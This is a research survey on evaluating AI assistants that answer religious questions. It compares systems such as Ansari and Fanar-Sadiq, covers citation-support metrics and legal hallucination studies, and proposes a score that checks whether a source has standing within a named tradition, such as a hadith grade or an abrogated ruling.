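During one Ramadan, people rated Ansari's answers to 34 questions at an average of 4.41 out of 5. They found references in 82% of the answers and no fabrications. The sample is small enough that a system that fabricated something in 8% of its answers would still have about a 6% chance of producing no fabrications. The fabrication result also covers only whether sources exist, not whether the sayings in them are authentic. An answer could cite "Seek knowledge, even in China" from al-Bayhaqi's real collection and present it as the Prophet's words without inventing a source.

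About 65% of Ansari's answers cite primary sources, and some of the rest are presumably replies to greetings or off-topic messages. That figure counts weak and authentic hadith alike, so it doesn't measure the standing of the sources cited. Kadous and colleagues reviewed 1,914 pieces of user feedback, in which the most common complaints were that Ansari got stuck in loops, was wrong, or didn't answer the question. This feedback doesn't measure standing either, because users who can't recognise a weak hadith are unlikely to complain about one.

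The results on *IslamicMMLU* are more informative. In May 2026 Ansari led the public leaderboard with 94.2%, just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 93.8%. On hadith it scored 95.8% against 93.0%. Kadous and colleagues don't give a separate score for grading, but the hadith score implies a minimum. It is the average of four tasks, so Ansari's scores on them add up to about 383. Even with full marks on the other three, Ansari must have identified at least 83% of the grades correctly. If it only matched Gemini 3 Flash on those three, it got about 94% on grading, compared with Gemini's 82.9%.

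This suggests, but doesn't prove, that returning a grade with each hadith helps. Ansari may have run on a stronger base model than Gemini 3 Flash, and the benchmark's "fabricated hadith" are lines of poetry. On law, Ansari scored 87.2% despite its encyclopedia, slightly below Gemini 3 Flash's 89.1%.

The leaderboard also shows that Ansari leans towards the Shafi'i school, though Kadous and colleagues give no figure. Ansari's instructions require it to present the main positions, but the test allows only single-letter answers. The result therefore doesn't show whether Ansari presents those positions in ordinary conversations or favours Shafi'i rulings there too.

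On IslamicLegalBench, the benchmark's own researchers ran Ansari when it used Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the percentages for Ansari and for GPT-5, which answered without Ansari's search tools:

| | Correct | Partly correct | Incorrect | Declined | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | 64.5 | 23.9 | 11.2 | 0.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5 | 67.7 | 18.6 | 13.7 | 0.1 | 21.3 |

All incorrect answers count towards the hallucination rate. Without them, the rate is 10.2% for Ansari and 7.6% for GPT-5. Ansari was wrong less often, but it gave more answers that were partly right and contained a false detail. This 2.6-point difference is small enough that it may not be meaningful.

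The two systems use different models, so comparing them doesn't show whether retrieval helps. A fair comparison would test Gemini 3.1 Pro with and without the tools. The closest available comparison is between an earlier version of Ansari, which used Claude and scored 66.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone, which scored 65.6%. That would be a gain of 1.3 points if Ansari also used Sonnet 4.5. Many of the questions are also about particular legal books, which Ansari's library doesn't seem to include.

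When a question contained a false assumption, Ansari challenged it 96.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for GPT-5. This should help a user who asks how to observe an abrogated rule, provided the model can identify the rule as abrogated. The base model probably explains much of this result, since the Claude version of Ansari accepted false assumptions in 9.8% of cases and the Gemini version in 3.9%.

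None of these tests measured how often Ansari presents a minority opinion as mainstream, so there is no direct evidence that its rule against doing so works.

### Routing, quotations and calculators in Fanar-Sadiq

Fanar-Sadiq uses different tools for different kinds of questions. To choose one, a language model sorts each question into one of nine categories, including legal rulings, Qur'an verses, inheritance, prayer times and general knowledge. If the model's confidence is below 0.5, the program compares the question with stored examples. In a test on 705 real questions, Abbas and colleagues found that the system chose the right category 90.1% of the time, about as often as GPT-5 did without any special setup.

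Fanar-Sadiq returns Qur'an verses word for word, but Abbas and colleagues leave stronger checks on hadith quotations to future work. The system therefore best protects the Qur'an from misquotation, even though it is the text that models already quote most reliably.

For inheritance questions, the model extracts the relatives from the question, and a calculator with fixed rules works out the shares, giving separate results where schools disagree. Abbas and colleagues compared the calculator's results with published fatwas, using GPT-5 as the judge, and found that they matched in 802 of 883 cases, or 91%. A second run with a different setup gave 84.5%, so the measured accuracy evidently depends on how the researchers extract and judge the cases.

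The calculator for zakat, the annual alms that Muslims owe on wealth above a threshold, shows only one result where scholars disagree. Scholars set the threshold at the value of either 85 grams of gold or 595 grams of silver, and the calculator uses whichever is lower. If gold costs $100 a gram and silver $1, the thresholds are $8,500 and $595. A user with $5,000 in savings would then owe $125 by the silver threshold and nothing by the gold one. Abbas and colleagues justify using the lower threshold by the benefit to the poor, which is a respectable scholarly position. But a user who sees only the $125 might not realise that other scholars would ask for nothing. The calculator could show both results, as the inheritance calculator does.

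Fanar-Sadiq also provides better evidence than Ansari that such tools improve answers, because the researchers also tested the Fanar model alone. The full system raised accuracy from 48.2% to 65.4% on IslamicFaithQA, a set of 3,810 questions, and from 44.5% to 65.1% on a set of fatwa questions. These scores measure agreement with a reference answer, not whether the system cited sources of suitable standing or mentioned other opinions.

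### Why retrieval may not help with grading

Nobody has published an explanation for Fanar-Sadiq's low grading score on *IslamicMMLU* (47.4%), so the following is conjecture.

The most likely cause is that the library contains the hadith but not their grades. Abbas and colleagues list no grade among the details for each passage, and none of the nine categories is for looking up a hadith. If so, a search would return the right words, which is enough to fill in a blank, but the model would have to guess the grade.

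The library may also contain a report's grade, but in a different passage from the report itself. Al-Tirmidhi often puts his verdict after the report, so a program that divides his book into short pieces could separate the two. Commentaries may discuss a weak narrator several pages after quoting the report.

A third possibility is that the system has trouble with multiple-choice questions. Abbas and colleagues suggest this as a reason for its modest score of 72.2% on inheritance questions, where it has to match a calculated result to one of the options. The format is unlikely to be the main reason for the poor grading, since the missing-word questions were also multiple-choice.

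Researchers could separate these explanations by asking the same grading questions with no passage, with the hadith alone, and with the hadith and its grade. If the score rises only in the last case, the library needs better data. If it stays low even with the grade, the model is not using the data it receives.

### Excluding, down-ranking or labelling

A developer whose library includes grades can remove the low-graded reports, lower their scores in the ranking, or leave their scores unchanged and attach a label. The following example uses invented relevance scores for four reports about learning. The search passes only the top two to the model.

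A user may ask a general question, such as "What did the Prophet say about seeking knowledge?", or a question about authenticity, such as "Did the Prophet really say to seek knowledge even in China?" The program ranks less authentic reports lower by multiplying each report's relevance score by 1 if the report is authentic, 0.9 if it is good and 0.5 if it is weak.

| Report | Grade in the library | General question: relevance | After down-ranking | Authenticity question: relevance | After down-ranking |
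|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Seek knowledge, even unto China" | Weak | 0.91 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
| "Seeking knowledge is an obligation upon every Muslim" | Good | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| God eases the way to Paradise for those who seek knowledge | Authentic | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| God gives understanding of religion to those he favours | Authentic | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Excluding weak reports works well for the general question, giving the model the reports about obligation and Paradise. Down-ranking selects the same two in the opposite order. With labels alone, the model receives the China saying and the report about obligation. It can warn the user that the China saying is weak, but it has no authentic report to offer instead.

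Exclusion fails completely on the authenticity question. With the China saying removed from the library, the model receives two other reports about learning but nothing about the saying itself. It can answer from memory, which defeats the purpose of retrieval, or reply that it found nothing. The user can't tell from that reply whether critics rejected the saying, the library never included it, or the search missed it. El Ganadi and colleagues' system has this limitation. Its fixed reply is correct for a forgery, but it would give the same reply for an authentic hadith found only in Muslim's collection. They also found that their strict similarity threshold sometimes excluded relevant reports from al-Bukhari's collection.

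Down-ranking also fails here, because the China saying falls to third place and the search passes on only two reports. Multiplying weak reports by 0.6 instead of 0.5 would raise its score to 0.58 and put it first, but a developer has no obvious way to choose between these numbers. A report graded "fabricated" in the library would probably get an even lower multiplier, which would make the reports users most need to ask about the hardest to find. Of the three methods, only labelling reliably gives the model both the saying and its grade.

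All three methods also depend on whose grades the library uses. Al-Nawawi called the report about obligation weak. If the library followed him, exclusion would remove that report, and the user who asked the general question would see only the two authentic reports, with no sign that a critic's disputed judgement had changed the answer.

The best arrangement is probably to keep every report, label it with the verdict and the critic's name, and reserve one of the places for the most relevant authentic report. This would give the user with the general question something reliable without hiding the China saying from the other user. Each label would add only a few tokens (words or pieces of words) to a typical Ansari conversation of about 100,000. A system like Fanar-Sadiq could also add a category for questions about authenticity and turn off any down-ranking for them.

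Labels are especially useful for abrogated verses, such as Qur'an 4:43, and disputed books, such as 2 Maccabees, because an assistant still needs them for other questions.

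## What citation checks measure, and how standing could be added

Labels in a library help users only if they affect the answers, so developers also need a way to test the answers. Researchers have published many citation checks since 2021. Most measure whether a source supports the claim it is cited for, and a few rate the quality of sources, but a search found none that looks up a source's standing in a religious tradition.

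### Citation recall and citation precision

Many of these checks build on a test from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement is attributable to a source if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true "according to" the source. The reader first fills in anything the statement leaves to context. If a chatbot writes "he was 25 years old" about George Harrison, the claim to test is that Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A source that gives his date of birth and the album's release date passes, although the reader has to subtract to get his age.

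The framework, Attributable to Identified Sources, omits standing on purpose, and Rashkin and colleagues write that source quality needs separate measures. Its wording also makes the China saying look better than it should, because it adds "according to" and the source to the claim being checked. The sentence "According to al-Bayhaqi's report, Muslims should seek knowledge even in China" is true. But if the chatbot left out that opening phrase, the person checking the citation judges a more careful sentence than the one the user read.

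Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, turned the idea into two automatic scores for a benchmark called ALCE. They used a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. Let φ(passages, statement) be 1 if the passages imply the statement and 0 if they do not. For a statement *s* that cites a set of passages *C*:

recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1; otherwise 0

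Citation recall is the average over all statements in the answer, so it measures how much of the answer its citations support. For each cited passage *c*:

precision(*c*) = 1 if recall(*s*) = 1 and *c* is not irrelevant; otherwise 0

A passage *c* is irrelevant if it does not support the statement *s* alone (φ(*c*, *s*) = 0) and the other passages together do support it (φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1). Citation precision is averaged over all citations.

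Suppose an answer states that the Prophet told Muslims to seek knowledge even in China, and cites both a weak hadith reported by al-Bayhaqi and Qur'an 20:114, which is about praying for more knowledge. Recall is 100% because the hadith implies the statement. The verse doesn't imply the statement, and the hadith supports it alone, so the verse counts as irrelevant and precision falls to 50%. The assistant could raise precision to 100% by citing only the weak hadith.

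The formulas can't detect this problem because they use only the words of the passages and the statement. If al-Bukhari had included the China saying in the same words, a citation to his collection would get the same scores.

Selecting answers by these scores therefore improves how well the citations support the claims, but not necessarily the standing of the sources. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest citation recall. On one set of factual questions, this raised recall from 73.6% to 84.8%. With religious questions, the same method would favour any passage that states the claim directly, as the China saying does.

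### How later checks changed the scores

Much of the later work refined the test of whether a source supports a claim. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes checks that use a general language model to judge support, and a method, ALiiCE, that splits sentences into separate claims. Splitting would help with a sentence such as "The Prophet praised learning and told Muslims to travel to China for it", whose two claims need different sources.

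The survey also describes citation overlap, which compares an answer's citations with a list of correct ones prepared in advance. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), another survey, notes that such measures depend on a complete list and do not test whether the cited sources support the answer. Citation overlap could account for a source's standing if hadith scholars wrote the list, but they would have to write a new one for every question.

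*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluates reports by 14 models and separately tests whether each link works, whether the page is relevant and whether it supports the claim. Links worked more than 94% of the time for 12 of the models, but the cited pages could fail to support nearly half of the claims. A working link to al-Bayhaqi's report would pass all three tests.

Credibility can affect the score in a method by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*. They give the example of a science-fiction film script that correctly explains inertia but is a less credible source than a physics book. Their method rates the citations for a statement from 1 to 5:

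rating = *f*(*C*; *S*, *R*, *Q*)

*C* stands for the cited passages, *S* for everything the search returned, *R* for the whole answer and *Q* for the user's question. Human annotators could suggest adding a more credible source from the search results, and 6.7% of their recorded decisions were suggestions of this kind. The automatic version's ratings of individual statements correlated with human ratings at 0.73, compared with 0.41 for a recall score like ALCE's.

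The formula still has no separate term for standing, because credibility depends on the judge's impression. A judge who knew the hadith literature might replace the China saying with an authentic report, but only if the search had returned one. The annotators were data professionals working on general questions, so the results do not show how well the method would handle religious sources.

### Scores for the source itself

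*SourceBench* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates web pages on eight scales, including accuracy, neutrality, the author's accountability and the site's reputation. These ratings describe the page, not the report it quotes, so a university library that hosts al-Bayhaqi's collection could score well for authority whatever the standing of the report. A page gets full marks for neutrality if it is clinical in tone and does not promote a single agenda, so an encyclical might lose points even when it is the best source for what the Church teaches.

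The closest published measure to standing is in *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026), which rates six kinds of publication from 1 to 5 on their suitability for each of ten subject areas. A personal blog, for example, may be suitable for a question about cooking but not for a medical one. Standing also depends on what a source is used for.

They applied the table to 761,495 citations from ten models with web search. The source was unsuitable in 27.1% of cases, and the answer misrepresented the source in 30.6%. In 19.8% of cases, the only fault was an unsuitable source. A check on support would pass all of these, which make up nearly three quarters of the unsuitable citations. Some models did well on one measure and badly on the other. GPT-5 cited unsuitable sources in 8.0% of cases but misrepresented its sources in 42.3%, while the rates for a Claude Haiku model were 30.1%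 and 12.3%.

The table is too coarse for religious sources. It would probably put al-Bukhari's and al-Bayhaqi's collections in the same category, along with everything on the Vatican's website. A check on standing needs a record for each hadith or document, and sometimes for a single sentence, as with Pius XII's definition of the Assumption.

### IslamicEval 2025

In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) report on a competition to build programs that check Islamic quotations and find passages that answer religious questions. The organisers count 13 teams in the final phase, although one, Burhan AI, appears in the results of both parts of the competition.

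For the part on quotations, six models answered 251 questions and cited verses and hadith as evidence. Specialists then marked each quotation as correct or incorrect. ALLaM, an Arabic model, quoted 84% of its verses and 59% of its hadith correctly, while the small model Llama-3.1-8B managed 5% and 1%. The competing programs had to repeat the specialists' work:

| Task | Best score | Score for a trivial strategy |
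|---|---|---|
| Find the quotations in an answer (F1) | 90.06% | 36.17%, by marking nothing |
| Judge whether each is correct (accuracy) | 89.82% | 70.00%, by calling everything correct |
| Correct the wrong ones (accuracy) | 68.18% | 67.52%, by calling every error uncorrectable |

Correction was by far the hardest task. About two thirds of the misquotations had no real verse or hadith close enough to restore, so a program could score 67.52% without correcting anything. The best program scored less than one point higher. That small gain may understate how many quotations it fixed, because it could also have lost points by turning invented quotations into real verses.

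In the question-answering part, programs searched 1,266 Qur'an passages and the 2,254 hadith in an abridged edition of al-Bukhari's collection. The best mean average precision over the top ten results was 0.3351, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. Experts also struggled to agree on which passages answered a question. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa for several judges, was only 0.283 for the Qur'an and 0.235 for hadith.

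The competition accounts for standing only through its choice of texts. The specialists checked quoted hadith against the six main Sunni collections. The hadith of Mu'adh is in two of them, so an accurate quotation of it would count as correct, although many critics call it weak. The China saying is in none of the six, so even an exact quotation from al-Bayhaqi would presumably count as incorrect. The abridgement used in the search task contains only hadith that its compiler considered authentic, so programs had no weak reports to avoid.

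### A check that includes standing

A fuller check would examine each statement together with each source cited for it. It would also need to know which tradition to apply, such as Sunni Islam and its Hanafi school. It could proceed in six steps:

1. Identify the source. The program looks for a record that matches both the reference and the quoted words. In a log that Mushtaq and colleagues published, an answer gave "There is no compulsion in religion" as Qur'an 2:62, but the words come from 2:256. IslamicEval ignored verse numbers and would have missed this.
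2. Compare the wording. The program accepts recognised readings and translations and flags other differences.
3. Test support. A model judges whether the passage implies the statement, as in citation recall.
4. Look up the standing. The record gives the source's grade, whether the ruling is still in force, which communities accept the book, and how the tradition ranks the opinion. Each entry names the authority behind it.
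5. Work out what the sentence needs. "A report says" requires only that the report exists. "The Prophet said" requires an acceptable grade. "You must" also requires a ruling that is still in force and that the user's school follows.
6. Compare the two. The citation passes if its standing is adequate for the sentence or if the answer tells the reader what is lacking.

The last step can produce a score. For each citation *c*, let *V*(*c*) be 1 if it passes steps 1 to 3, *A*(*c*) be 1 if its standing is adequate, and *D*(*c*) be 1 if the answer discloses the shortfall. With *m* citations:

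standing score = Σ *V*(*c*) × max(*A*(*c*), *D*(*c*)) / *m*

A general warning should not count as disclosure. El Ganadi (2026), in *The Illusion of Knowledge*, notes that in March 2026 the interfaces of ChatGPT, Claude and Fanar warned users that answers might contain errors. Such a warning is the same whether an answer cites al-Bukhari's collection or a forgery. If it counted, a model could get full marks by adding "scholars may differ" to every sentence. The disclosure has to match what the program found in step 4.

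If the library has no record of a source's standing, the check should report this separately instead of passing or failing the citation. If the user's tradition is unknown, the program can repeat step 4 for several traditions and test whether the answer identifies which tradition's source it uses.

### An answer with ten citations

The following example is invented. A Hanafi Muslim asks an assistant several questions at once, and the answer has ten statements with one citation each:

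| Statement | Source cited | Supports it? | Standing adequate or disclosed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muslims should pray for more knowledge | Qur'an 20:114 | Yes | Yes |
| The Prophet said to seek knowledge even in China | Al-Bayhaqi | Yes | No: weak |
| Wine is forbidden | Qur'an 5:90 | Yes | Yes |
| Muslims must not pray while drunk | Qur'an 4:43 | Yes | Yes: this part is in force |
| A widow must receive a year's maintenance | Qur'an 2:240 | Yes | No: most jurists hold that it lapsed |
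| The Prophet said that actions are judged by intentions | Al-Bukhari | Yes | Yes |
| In a report that many critics call weak, the Prophet approves of Mu'adh using his own judgement | Abu Dawud | Yes | Yes: disclosed |
| You may hold a funeral prayer for someone whose body is elsewhere | Al-Shafi'i | Yes | No: another school |
| A couple may marry for a fixed period | *Al-Kafi* | Yes | No: a Shia collection |
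| Prayer in a group earns twenty-seven times the reward | Qur'an 2:43 | No | Not tested |

Nine of the ten citations support their statements, so citation recall and citation precision are both 90%. Only five also have adequate or disclosed standing, so the standing score is 50%. A developer who saw only the 90% scores would probably look for a better source for the last statement and leave the other four problems alone.

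The assistant could correct those four without finding new sources. It could call the China saying weak, mention that most jurists consider the widow's year replaced, attribute the funeral ruling to the Shafi'i school, and explain that Twelver Shia Muslims accept temporary marriage but Sunnis do not. The standing score would then rise to 90%.

### Looking up a verdict or asking a model

In step 4, a developer could ask a language model whether each source is weak instead of looking up its grade. This avoids building a database, but even a fairly accurate model would produce many false alarms.

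Suppose that 20 of 100 citations are weak and that the model is right 83% of the time, on weak and sound citations alike. These figures are only illustrative, although 83% is close to the best grading score on *IslamicMMLU*. The expected results are:

| | Weak | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the citation | 16.6 | 13.6 | 30.2 |
| Model passes the citation | 3.4 | 66.4 | 69.8 |

When 20 of 100 citations are weak, the model flags about 30, and only 55% of those flags are correct. There are many false alarms because sound citations outnumber weak ones four to one. If only 5 of the 100 citations were weak, about a fifth of the flags would be correct. With 20 weak citations, the model would have to be right about 97% of the time for nine in ten of its flags to be correct.

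Real models may also make one kind of mistake more often than the other. *Visual Sanad* (2026) tested whether models can verify citations of the Qur'an in images. Strong models could, but many open-weight models were poor at telling valid citations from invalid ones and tended to call them valid. A judge with this tendency would raise fewer false alarms but miss more weak sources.

Now suppose a database has verdicts for 90 of the 100 citations, including 18 of the 20 weak ones. If the program matches each of the 90 to the right record, it flags only those 18. It also lists the ten citations without a record for a person to check. Each verdict comes with the critic's name, so a reader can look up the verdict and dispute it.

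But matching citations to records is not always reliable. In IslamicEval, the best programs judged only 86.63% of hadith quotations correctly, and a lookup that starts from the wrong report returns the wrong grade. Assistants that use retrieval can avoid much of this problem because the search can return the record's number with the text. Models are still useful for checking whether a source supports an answer and whether the answer's wording matches the source's recorded standing.

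### Problems with the records

Developers would have to decide how the check handles reports that hadith critics disagree about, such as "Seeking knowledge is an obligation upon every Muslim". The check could mark these reports as disputed and require the answer to mention the dispute. But critics often disagree, so if one dissenter were enough, the label might cover much of the hadith literature. A higher threshold would make the label more useful but require developers to judge which dissent to ignore.

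Reference numbers vary between editions. One common numbering of Muslim's collection ends at 3033, while another, which counts repeated versions separately, goes above 7,500. "Muslim 2500" can therefore refer to two different reports. Each record needs to list the numbers used in the main editions. When a quotation matches a verse of the Qur'an next to the one cited, the program should check whether the verses may be numbered differently before it reports an error. Records for the Catechism also need a date, because paragraph 2267 kept its number when its text changed.

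The same report can also appear in several collections. *IslamicMMLU* avoided this in its questions about sources by using only hadith found in exactly one of the six Sunni books, but a check on real answers can't choose which hadith it covers. A saying may have a weak chain in the book the answer cites and a sound chain in another. The attribution to the Prophet would then be acceptable, although the assistant could have cited a better source.

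A database could group the versions of a saying and store a separate grade for each chain of transmission. But a small difference in wording can change a ruling, and a program that treated two versions as identical could give one a grade that belongs only to the other.

### Grading the programs that carry a claim

Even a correct record can be distorted before it reaches the user. A program that splits a handbook into passages may cut off a correction, and a model that summarises the passage may present one jurist's opinion as the school's rule. Raja proposes grading such programs much as hadith critics graded narrators (*rijal*).

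In his framework, each claim carries an isnad, a list of everything that handled it, from the original source to the model that writes the answer. A register grades each handler as reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected, separately for each subject. The claim takes the lowest grade in its chain, and it counts as weak if a step is missing. A new model version starts without a grade. Independent chains can raise a claim's grade, but only up to a limit and only if at least one is good enough.

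Raja adapts the weakest-link rule for programs that write. A program that only copies or shortens a text can lose information but cannot restore it. A model that writes a summary may repair an earlier mistake or introduce a new one. It can therefore raise the grade only if other evidence supports the repair, and never above the model's own grade.

A separate program compares the claim with the knowledge base's existing content and labels it consistent, contradictory or unverifiable. The system releases the claim if it is consistent and its chain is reliable. If the chain is reliable but the claim contradicts the existing content, an expert reviews it. If the chain is weak, the system isolates the claim. The system blocks any claim with a rejected handler, regardless of its content.

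Raja tested the system on physics textbooks by planting errors such as swapped digits and reversed signs. The system blocked all 4,057 claims that had passed through a rejected program, about 29% of the claims it evaluated. That program was set to corrupt only about 15% of the claims it handled, so most of the blocked claims were probably correct, just as a hadith graded weak can still be true.

None of the claims that the system released contained a planted error, but it released only 4.8% of claims in the main comparison. The program that checked content relied mostly on shared words and classified most claims as unverifiable. Raja simulated a human reviewer who never made mistakes, so the absence of errors may be due more to the reviewer than to the grades. He concludes that the experiment doesn't show an advantage over simpler methods that release the same share of claims.

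Nobody appears to have tested the framework on religious answers. It could detect a program that often garbles hadith, but it would not detect that al-Bayhaqi's report, accurately copied, is a weak hadith. Raja includes the original source in the chain, so a developer could in principle add the source's standing there. However, he graded his physics sources by their publishers' reputation, and that method would not distinguish between two reports in the same collection.

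The framework also assumes that each claim is either true or false, but the right ruling can depend on the user's school. An earlier trial on physics textbooks found 19 contradictions, all between statements that were correct within their own area, such as the classical and quantum formulas for momentum. These were resolved by keeping both statements and adding the conditions under which each applies. Hanafi and Shafi'i rulings on the same prayer need similar treatment, with each labelled by school.

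## Whether a citation check should judge standing

A developer can judge a source's standing as part of checking whether it supports a claim, judge it separately, or leave it out. The choice depends partly on what it means for a source to support a claim about a religion.

### The case for a single test

Suppose an answer states that Islam teaches Muslims to seek knowledge even in China, and cites al-Bayhaqi's report. Getting from the report to the claim takes two premises:

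1. The report tells Muslims to seek knowledge even in China.
2. Islam teaches what this report says.

An ordinary attribution check tests only the first premise. Most of the critics who examined the report would reject the second premise, so on this view the report doesn't support the claim, however closely the wording matches. "Islam forbids X" is a claim about what a tradition holds, so a text that the tradition rejects is poor evidence for it. Likewise, nobody would accept a repealed statute as support for a statement about what California requires of landlords today.

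There is also a practical argument for counting standing towards support. Developers compare models by their main scores and can easily leave an optional, separate score for standing out of a report, especially when it is the lower one. If the support score included standing, a developer could not advertise that 90% of citations were supported while half of them misled the user.

### The case for two tests

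The missing premise shows that the citation is defective, but that doesn't mean the same test should check both whether a source supports the answer and whether it has standing. A careful reader with no religious training can compare al-Bayhaqi's words with the answer, but needs an expert or a record of experts' verdicts to judge the standing of those words.

Standing also depends on the reader's religious tradition. 2 Maccabees 12 praises prayer for the dead whoever is reading it, but the book is scripture for Catholics and not for Baptists. A single test of both content and standing would mark the same citation "supported" for a Catholic and "unsupported" for a Baptist.

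A combined score also doesn't show why citations failed. If half of them fail, the model may have misread its sources, which calls for a better model, or it may have read them perfectly from a library that doesn't grade its texts, which calls for better data.

The two tests are not completely separate. Someone who doesn't know that Hanafis use *wajib* in their own way could misjudge support as well as standing. But most examples in the earlier sections involve plain statements that an ordinary reader can compare with a source.

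### How legal evaluations treat overruled cases

American lawyers check both the content and the standing of a case. They read it to see what the court decided, then look it up in a citator, a service such as Shepard's or KeyCite that records how later courts treated it. A case is "good law" if no later decision has taken away its authority.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three legal research assistants that use retrieval: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They put 202 questions to each in the spring of 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Seventy of the questions depended on place or time, for instance because a court had overturned a case or appeal courts disagreed.

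The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong, or if it was right but cited a source that did not support it. They treated a source's standing as part of whether it supported the answer, so a correct answer that relied on an overruled case, or on a case from the wrong jurisdiction, counted as a hallucination even if the answer reported the case accurately.

Lexis+ AI and Practical Law each hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw on one in three. A source without authority for the question contributed to 38% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI, 34% from Practical Law and 23% from Westlaw, or roughly 6 to 8% of each product's answers overall. The products have changed since, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

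These figures cover the wrong jurisdiction, statute or court as well as overruled cases. The researchers give no separate numbers for overruled cases or mistakes about the rank of courts, but they give examples of both. Westlaw's assistant generated a claim that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which a state court has no power to do. Lexis+ AI presented a California rule about searching cars as good law and cited the decision that had overruled it.

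Looking up a source's standing can miss that a rule it describes has been abandoned. In a trial run that is not part of the results, Lexis+ AI described a test for abortion laws that the US Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a real case that explained the test. No court had overturned that case, and the citator gave it a positive symbol, so a program that looked up only the cited document would have passed the citation. A respected handbook that quotes an opinion its school has abandoned could cause the same mistake, so a record of standing has to cover the ruling as well as the book.

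Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *LegalCiteTrust*, evaluated Chinese legal research reports with three scores for each citation. Existence (*E*) measures whether the source can be found, fidelity (*F*) whether the report describes it faithfully, and applicability (*A*) whether it supports the claim. They multiply the three:

trust = *E* × *F* × *A*

An expired statute gets 0.5 for existence. If the report describes it accurately and cites it for a claim it supports, its trust score is 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. A statute in force also scores 0.5 (1 × 0.5 × 1) if the report omits its key condition. The researchers publish the three averages separately, but the average for existence still mixes expired statutes with invented ones. Court cases get full marks for existence once the program finds them, even if a later court rejected them.

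Vals AI's *VLAIR* scored the quality of sources separately from the correctness of answers. Lawyers and law librarians scored four AI products on about 200 questions of American law. Accuracy made up 50% of the total, "authoritativeness" 40% and presentation 10%. The three specialist legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but were 6 points ahead on authoritativeness. That lead adds only 2.4 points to the total, so a reader who saw only the total could easily miss it. The authoritativeness score covers whether sources are relevant as well as valid, so it does not measure standing alone. At least one of the tested companies is also a Vals AI customer.

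Lawyers' habits support checking both things, and the trouble with the merged scores is a good reason to report them separately.

### Where the comparison with law breaks down

The US Supreme Court can end a dispute about federal law, and it often states outright that it is overruling a case. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, could therefore start from a published list of 236 pairs of overruling and overruled decisions. Given the full text of the later opinion, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the overruled decision 73% of the time and GPT-5 71%. GPT-5 was correct 82% of the time for opinions since 1954 but only 35% for those before 1882, of which there were just 17. Newer models may do better, but these results come from opinions in which the court had announced the change.

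Abrogation in the Quran is harder to check, because most abrogating verses don't mention the verse they replace and no court can decide between scholars' lists of abrogated verses. The Catholic Church is more like a legal system, but the dispute over the death penalty shows that even a pope's revision of the Catechism may not settle a question.

Schools of Islamic law are better compared to American federal appeals courts, which sometimes interpret the same statute differently. Lawyers then give the rule "in the Sixth Circuit" and, if it matters, the rule elsewhere. "In the Hanafi school" works much the same way, except that no higher court will settle the difference, and a Muslim's school depends on upbringing or choice rather than where they live.

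This suggests that a citation check should report a source's standing relative to a named tradition and a named authority. For example, it could say "weak according to al-Bayhaqi, and most Sunni critics who graded it agree" instead of just "weak". Such answers may be harder for models to write. In Vals AI's test, scores were 14 points lower on questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, though there were only 14 such questions.

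### Minority views

A check that follows the majority view could gradually remove minority readings from a model's answers. Suppose a developer trains a model to raise its standing score, and the records list 2:240, the verse on the widow's year, only as lapsed. Every answer that gives the Ahmadi reading counts as an error, and the next version stops mentioning it. Ahmad points out that Islamic legal scholarship treats disagreement (*ikhtilaf*) as a normal and often productive result of careful reasoning. Chatbots tend to produce one fluent answer, which can make a single opinion look like the norm, and a check that gives each source a single verdict would make this worse.

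An answer avoids much of the problem if it names the tradition that holds a view. For example, "Most jurists hold that the widow's year lapsed, but Ahmadi writers disagree" would pass the check. The check could even protect minorities, because it would flag an assistant that told a Shia user a report was fabricated when only Sunni critics had rejected it.

Part of the objection still holds, because somebody has to decide which groups get an entry. Listing the Ahmadi view under "Islam" takes a side in the dispute over whether Ahmadis are Muslims, and so does leaving it out. Small communities are also less likely to have a database that a developer can use.

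A tradition's records reflect the views of those who held recognised authority in it. A check would label Zagano's case for women deacons a scholar's opinion, no matter how good her historical evidence was. That label is accurate, but users may take "low standing" to mean "wrong". Standing can also change. Ibn Taymiyya's view of triple divorce had low standing in his own school for centuries before Egypt made it law.

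### When the graders disagree

Legal citators also disagree. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, report that earlier comparisons found that the main commercial services missed or mislabelled a substantial share of the cases that later courts had treated negatively. Their own test uses 239 pairs of cases from one of those comparisons. More than one label was acceptable for 46 pairs, or 19%, even after they left out relationships on which experts might reasonably disagree. At best, models chose an acceptable label 79% of the time from five broad categories and 68% of the time from the full set of detailed labels.

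Lawyers still use citators even though graders disagree, so disagreement doesn't make judging standing pointless. Demir and Canbaz gave a model credit if it matched any acceptable label. That is reasonable when the choice is between "criticised" and "questioned", but it would not work for hadith, where verdicts can be much further apart. Al-Fattani called the China wording fair, so under this rule an assistant could present it as the Prophet's words and pass.

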